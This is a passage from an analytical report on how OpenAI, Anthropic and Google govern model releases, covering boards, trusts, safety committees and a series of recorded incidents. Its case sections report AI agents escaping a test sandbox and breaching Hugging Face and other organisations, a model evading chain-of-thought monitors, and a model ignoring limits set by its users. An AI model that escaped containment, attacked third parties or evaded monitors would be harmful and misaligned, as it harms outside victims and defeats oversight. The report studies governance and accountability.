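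Critics also doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributes those decisions to the company's own safety standards, so they are weak evidence of the committee's influence.

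The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and refers to "the OpenAI Board of Directors" as if there were one board, but there are now two. OpenAI places the SSC under the foundation's board, so the right of reversal presumably belongs there as well, but the text could equally mean the company's board. OpenAI should settle this in its rewrite and give the SSC itself the power that Delaware's attorney general describes.

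A third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI Ireland provides the company's models in the EU. OpenAI must present material changes to the framework to this board and to the SSC "for oversight". The Irish directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, though this power is not explicit in the framework, and their refusal would not affect customers elsewhere.

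### Anthropic's joint approval rule

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally learn of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved it. The exception is reports that rely on marginal risk analysis, the comparison with rivals' models.

Anthropic applies the rule in two steps. If it determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must contain four additional discussions:

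1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
2. how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
3. what benefits come from keeping its existing models or building better ones;
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

Suppose several companies sell models that can break into hospital networks, and Anthropic's next model is slightly better at it. Anthropic's executives might reason that holding the model back would protect almost nobody, because attackers already have what they need. They may be right, but every company in the market could say the same, and if they all did, the danger would grow a little with each release. Executives competing with those companies are badly placed to judge this argument, which is a good reason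 to make them persuade someone else.

OpenAI can lower its safeguard requirements in response to a rival's model without first asking its board, if it meets the conditions in its framework. Google DeepMind considers rival models when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, and has not published any requirement for directors to agree. Of the three companies' published safety policies, only Anthropic's requires a body outside management to consent before the company's decision takes effect.

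The trustees therefore have a limited veto. They approve a report, which may cover several models and come out months after one of them is released. Anthropic does not explain what would happen to a model already on sale if the trustees rejected the report covering it. The RSO also interprets the phrase "a major role".

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If a report included both that admission and a long comparison with rivals, but the executives had not sought approval, the trustees would have good reason to ask why.

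### How the trust works

The LTBT's main power is to elect and replace some of Anthropic's directors. The share of seats it fills grew over time until it could choose a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the investors pick them.

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Shah was the chair, and Christiano was the only AI specialist.

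Electing directors is a slow way to influence a release. If the trustees thought releasing a model was reckless, they could replace a director, and the new director could then try to persuade the rest of the board to act. By then the public might have been using the model for months. The power works better as a threat, because executives who expect the trustees to choose most of the board have a reason to listen to them earlier.

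Anthropic has also given the trustees more direct powers. It must brief them regularly on model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses, and it shares its Frontier Safety Roadmap with them and the board. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, publicly or privately, and Anthropic must carry it out.

Anthropic selects the reviewers and needs the trust's approval for them, but it only has to consult the board. The trustees can therefore reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but they cannot appoint one Anthropic has not proposed. Anthropic also does not have to delay a release while a requested review is under way.

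A private review would let reviewers discuss a flaw in the filters without revealing it to attackers, and the trustees would still get an opinion from outside the company. But the public would not know whether the trustees had acted on that opinion.

### Doubts about the trust

In mid-2024, critics complained that the trust had elected one of the five directors when, by their count, it could already have chosen three. Only three trustees were left, and none had technical expertise in AI. The critics thought the trustees well suited to questions such as how to spread the benefits of AI widely but less suited to judging the quality of a safety test, though they did not accuse them of bad faith.

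The trust has since become harder to dismiss, because Anthropic has added a former dean of science at Harvard, as CNA reported, and the trustees can now commission expertise they lack. A scientist from another field still has to learn how a model can cheat on a test, but can tell a well-designed experiment from a weak one.

A second doubt concerns the duties of the directors the trust elects. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said in 2024 that they have the same obligations to stockholders as any other director. Some people concluded that these directors could not dismiss a chief executive if doing so would cost stockholders a great deal, in which case the trust's majority would mean little.

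That conclusion is probably wrong, and even one of the trust's critics thought so. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' interests against its public purpose. If they weighed both carefully and put the public interest first, they would have a reasonable defence in court. But Anthropic's directors would still have to consider the risk of a lawsuit as well as the danger, so they are less free than OpenAI's directors, who must disregard shareholders' interests on safety issues.

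The most serious doubt is whether the trust can last. The arrangement Anthropic announced included a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of investors change it, and outsiders complained that they did not know how large. Anthropic defends such a provision as protection in case the experiment goes wrong, and a company that gives people outside it control of its board has some reason to want one. But the trustees are a weaker check if investors they might disappoint can remove their powers. The planned share sale makes this more pressing because it will bring in investors who did not choose Anthropic for its trust.

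On balance, the trust is a real check on who governs Anthropic but a limited one on what Anthropic releases. The critics' argument was strongest when the trust could only elect directors. It is weaker now that the trustees have a say over Risk Reports, though only in cases that depend on comparisons with rivals.

### Google's AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council includes both Google managers and Alphabet directors. According to Google, its topics include spreading the benefits of the technology, supporting ambitious scientific projects, and agreeing national and international standards, as well as technical safety and security.

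Directors on a mixed council who regularly discuss these subjects with the people who run the research will understand a crisis better when one comes. But the council advises Google's management and Alphabet's board, which also supply its members, so a manager may help write the advice that directors receive about his own work.

Google has not said how many directors are members, who chairs the council, how often it meets, or whether it sees the safety assessments of individual models. Nor has Google described any power to delay a release, and the council's remit suggests that it has none. A director who heard something alarming there could take it to Alphabet's full board, which has the usual authority of a board over its executives. But the board also oversees the rest of Alphabet's businesses, so it can give a Gemini release only part of its attention.

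### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies, including all three developers, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

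OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so they probably need to do little to meet that part. Google has more to do if it intends to rely on the AGI Futures Council, because the council includes managers and so is not a board committee. Alphabet could meet the expectation by giving the job to non-executive directors.

The auditor could make more difference because directors depend heavily on what executives tell them. To give directors a second account, the auditor would have to report to the committee rather than the chief executive.

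Two things have followed so far. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). In November OpenAI cited its embedded assessors, one of which will report to the SSC, as support for its commitments under the accord.

### The bodies compared

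| Body | What it learns | Who sits on it | What it can block | Known use of its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Briefings on major releases, and any reports it requires | Directors of the foundation, chaired by Kolter in 2025 | A release, according to Delaware's attorney general | Reviewed o1's safety assessment |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Periodic briefings | Mostly people who also sat on the company's board in 2025 | Any decision, by reversing it | Weissman saw no evidence of any by October 2025 |
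| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports after approval, and quarterly updates on possible violations | Directors, some of them elected by the LTBT | A Risk Report that depends on marginal risk | Not public |
| LTBT | The same reports, and regular briefings on training and tests | Trustees with no equity in Anthropic | The same kind of Risk Report | Has elected directors |
| AGI Futures Council | Not public | Google managers and Alphabet directors | Nothing that Google has described | Not public |

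OpenAI's directors have the widest formal power, since they can reverse any decision. The LTBT has the most independent members and receives the most regular information, but neither company has combined both bodies' strengths in one body.

### Is a right to reverse enough?

A board's right to reverse a decision is more than enough to satisfy NIST's wording. The framework has no outcome about boards, and NIST's looser remarks on them concern only their authority and involvement. A board that receives regular briefings and can overturn the chief executive's decisions has both. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives remain responsible for the decision itself.

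There is also a practical argument for this division. If directors approved every model in advance, they would become part of management, and nobody independent would be left to judge the result. They would also struggle to keep up, as companies now release models every few weeks. For a similar reason, Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve changes to its tests in advance.

A company cannot take back every decision. If OpenAI launches a model through its own website and the SSC learns a few days later that the model's filter has failed, the company can switch the model off. Some people may already have used it to plan an attack, but the danger stops growing. If OpenAI had instead published the model for anyone to download, as it did with its open-weight models in August 2025, the directors could not undo the release by reversing their decision, because copies would already be on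 thousands of computers.

Training raises the same problem. Directors can halt a training run at any point, but an agent that escapes during one may cause damage within a weekend, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

A right to reverse decisions fits well with MANAGE 2.4, under which an organisation assigns responsibility for switching off systems that go wrong. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether to proceed, and when a release cannot be undone, that decision is the last point at which an overseer can help. OpenAI could keep its present rule for hosted models and require the SSC's consent before it publishes a model's weights or trains a model at the Critical level. There would be few such decisions each year, so the committee could study each one properly.

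Anthropic's directors can presumably overrule the chief executive under ordinary company law, but the Responsible Scaling Policy gives them no general right to reverse a decision about a model. The chief executive could argue that, outside the marginal risk cases, the policy leaves the "ultimate determination" to him and the RSO. Anthropic could remove that argument by adding a sentence like OpenAI's that gives the board this right, and it could extend the same right to the trust.

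## How the roles behaved in recorded cases

OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision about a model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can refuse to approve one. Neither company has announced any use of such a power against the chief executive. The public record is a scattered set of incidents, pauses, withheld models and late documents. The same questions apply to each case: who found the problem, who decided what to do, whether a named role took part publicly, what the company documented, and what changed.

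### A skipped approval in India

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's strongest models before they reached the public. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early form of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it corrected itself, saying that a small trial had mixed in results from the early model and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand but had approved it later.

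OpenAI's directors had found out by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting and asked about the missing approval. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

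On paper, the Deployment Safety Board had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has now, because its approval was a condition of release. But Microsoft's staff were able to start the test in India without asking the board. The board's later approval may have been sound, but it came after the test had reached users. No one has said publicly who at Microsoft decided to go ahead.

### Anthropic's lapses and its stricter safeguards

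In October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic reported its own failures. It had finished evaluations three days late and replaced some of the specified tests. It had also left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best, out of some tests. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to show the safety margin that the policy required between a model's present ability and the dangerous level.

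Anthropic concluded that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It promised to track gaps in its testing methods and improve its compliance checks. In its account, Anthropic did not credit the RSO or anyone else with finding the lapses. They happened while Sam McCandlish, then also chief technology officer, held the post, and he may have uncovered them or been the person who should have prevented them.

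Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that it missed a deadline by three days, since nobody outside the company could have checked. But it also decided for itself how serious the lapses were.

The RSO's role is much easier to see in the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 under Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied these stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model could do so.

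Anthropic described the process in the model's system card, the technical document that developers publish with a release. The Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, which a second internal team criticised. Both documents went to the chief executive and the RSO, who made the final decision. Jared Kaplan, who was RSO and chief scientist, explained the decision to Time magazine, saying that the company preferred to err on the side of caution.

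This decision is the best documented of the cases, with identified testers, critics and approvers. It is also some evidence against the worry that a chief scientist will go easy on his own department. Kaplan could have argued that nobody had proved the model dangerous, but he chose the more burdensome course. The case is only a weak test, however, because the safeguards were ready and the model went on sale the same day, so he did not have to choose between the rule and the launch.

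Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026 over whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It determined that the model had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Under the policy then in force, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

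The report covered much of the same material, so the practical difference may have been small. But when Anthropic was unsure in 2025 whether a model had crossed the weapons threshold, it acted as if the model had. In 2026 it was unsure about the research threshold and concluded that the model had not crossed it. It replaced the policy two weeks after that decision.

### Two disputed releases

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google held back the card because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model for safety. Google published the card on 16 April, and critics said it gave little information about tests for dangerous abilities.

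In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, some by outside testers.

The dispute was about whether millions of people using an "experimental" model counts as a release. Google's framework does not identify anyone who could decide this, and the public explanation came from a product executive. Google's safety report at the launch of Gemini 3 was an improvement, though the criticism may not have caused it.

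On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release lacked the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires at that level. If so, OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

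OpenAI rejected the allegation and said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that combine strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests suggested that this model lacked that ability.

OpenAI's reading is plausible, but the company offered it after the release, as a defense. The framework does not specify who resolves such ambiguities. If the SAG had written down its interpretation before the release, OpenAI could have answered the allegation by publishing it.

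### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has published much more about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 than any company has about any other case. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They got out, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI reconstructed the weeks before the breach in its technical report of 26 August. People inside the company had several chances to stop it.

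| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The information did not reach the leaders who later ran the response |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and to the message board | They advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, repaired it and restored it |
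| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not grasp what the message board meant | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence against OpenAI's own agents | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

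The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when on-call staff understood a good part of what was happening and still advised against stopping the test. OpenAI does not say who received that advice, whether anyone had the authority to reject it, or who approved the restart on 7 July. In its plan for preventing a repeat, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their return. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI account published the same day, commits the company to clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". These commitments suggest that staff did not already know who could make those decisions.

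Once OpenAI understood the scale of the problem, teams from across the company reported regularly to its executive leadership. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack. The company does not name the executives or say which of them ordered the shutdown.

The SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appear only at the end of the technical report's main text. There, OpenAI says the investigation and repairs "have been subject to review" through its established safety governance, and describes what the two bodies do. It does not report that either body recommended, decided or objected to anything, and "subject to review" could mean only that they were entitled to review the work.

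Their absence from the earlier events may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and only a few staff used it. A prototype in testing may not have counted as a deployment under the Preparedness Framework, in which case the SAG had no report to review. If so, the framework was poorly suited to the danger, because the model did its damage before anyone proposed to deploy it.

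Outside investigators learned a great deal about the agents but could say little about the managers, so they could not fill this gap. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and on 29 July it announced that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and access to staff, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period excludes the advice of 27 June, the response of 5 July, and the later week in which OpenAI failed to notice what its agents had done.

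After the breach, OpenAI changed who can stop a run. Its monitoring systems now send severe alerts to staff around the clock, and the people who receive one can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On-call staff no longer need a reason to stop a test, as they did in June, but a reason to let it continue. This gives them clearer authority than the Preparedness Framework gives the SAG. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which it describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

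### The August pause and the release of Astra

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI suspended use of its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It announced this second pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

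On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model that had no part in the breach, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, since it allowed tests and smaller training runs that met the new requirements. This looks consistent with the framework's rule on halting development at Critical, because OpenAI had specified controls and, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* points out, the August finding was preliminary. Only OpenAI could judge at the time whether the controls were good enough for a Critical model.

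OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Two days earlier it had published a plan to clarify who may approve such a restart, but it did not disclose who had approved this one. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It began releasing the model two days later.

This conclusion closely follows the wording of the framework, so the SAG and OpenAI Leadership presumably both took part. But the five articles that OpenAI published between 7 August and 3 September about Astra and the breach refer throughout to what "we" concluded, paused and restarted, and mention neither the SAG nor the SSC. The public statements came from executives. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*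 (2026). Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, told Axios that there was a strong sense of urgency across the sector.

The release also involved accepting a residual risk. After the breach, OpenAI had come to rely heavily on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. It added that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions, and that OpenAI was still investigating. This may well have been a reasonable risk to take. Under the framework, either Altman or his designee must have accepted it, but OpenAI has not said which.

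Six days after the release, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it appeared to be putting performance and profit first. He accused the company of knowingly making changes that would make abuse harder to detect and similar investigations harder to conduct. He called for mandatory independent audits and asked for answers by 24 September.

On the same day, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, to its board and to the SSC. He has worked on AI safety for the government at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to give the foundation the second separate director that Delaware required. It also gives Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, a colleague who can question a safety test in detail.

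### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. In July, when containment also failed, the alert that exposed the agents came eleven days after they first accessed the internet.

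OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press attributed it to earlier episodes in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Either or both could be right. The 30-minute rule may explain why staff stopped the first run, but someone senior must have ordered the wider pause, and OpenAI has not said who.

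Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. OpenAI had promoted the original Astra partly on its improvement in this respect, so releasing a successor that was worse would have been hard to defend. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back.

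This is the strongest example at OpenAI of a safety finding that stopped a launch. The company found the problem in its own tests, before any customer had the model, and the delay left it without a flagship product while it was competing with Anthropic and Google. The case could have shown how the SAG recommends and Leadership decides, but OpenAI has published only the outcome and a general reason, not the SAG's recommendation, if there was one.

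### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's and found it later than it should have. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Free Press Journal notes that the announcement followed OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

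On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The sequence is awkward, but the two positions are compatible because Anthropic's policy lets it pause when no rule requires it.

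It would still help to know whether Kaplan used that freedom. If he was still the RSO and ordered training to stop, that would be the best available answer to the objection that his two jobs conflict. It is equally possible that the security team asked for the pause and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed. The RSP does not clearly cover a test that accidentally attacks a third party, so Anthropic may have handled the matter as a security incident, outside the RSO's duties.

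As chief executive, Amodei can fairly answer for the earlier delay to the Mythos models, but he has not said who first proposed it or who resisted it.

US lawmakers responded to the disclosures, which also included one from Meta, by stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### What outsiders can infer

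| Case | Who found the problem | Who decided | Named role publicly tied to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| India test, 2022 | An OpenAI employee alerted a director | Unnamed Microsoft staff | Deployment Safety Board, which approved late |
| Anthropic's lapses, 2024 | Anthropic's own review | Not public | None known |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic's testers | The CEO and the RSO | RSO |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Journalists and campaigners | Not public | None known |
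| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Staff and monitoring tools, though Hugging Face announced it first | On-call staff before the breach, unnamed executives after it | SAG and SSC, for unspecified review |
| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's testers | Not public | None known |
| September pause, 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | Not public | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's testers | Not public | None known |
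| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Not public | None known |

The companies chose most of what the public knows about these cases, so the sample is skewed. Hugging Face would have announced its breach whatever OpenAI did, and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he spoke. A case with no outside victim and no former employee willing to talk will usually stay private. If Kaplan refused a model last spring and Amodei accepted his decision, or if Altman overruled the SAG, there might be no public record of it.

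A pause is also weak evidence about who has power. OpenAI's August pause could have happened because the SAG recommended it, the SSC insisted on it, Altman wanted it, or the security staff could not make the systems safe any faster. Government pressure is another possibility, though *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outsiders have no better grounds for crediting the SSC with the pause than for dismissing the committee as having no real power.

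A role may have been active even if no public record shows it. In November 2025 Kolter said that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. According to Fortune (2025), he can attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and see the information it receives on AI safety decisions. A chair who used that access to raise objections early might never need a formal order, and outsiders could not tell his committee from one that never objected.

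Confidentiality can be useful because executives may listen more readily to a director who will not embarrass them, and a published disagreement about a filter could reveal its weaknesses to attackers. But a company can protect the details and still publish who advised, who decided and whether they agreed. OpenAI did part of this in August 2025, when the model card for its open-weight models stated that the SAG had reviewed the tests and concluded that the models did not reach the High level. A similar sentence about GPT-6.1 Astra would not help attackers.
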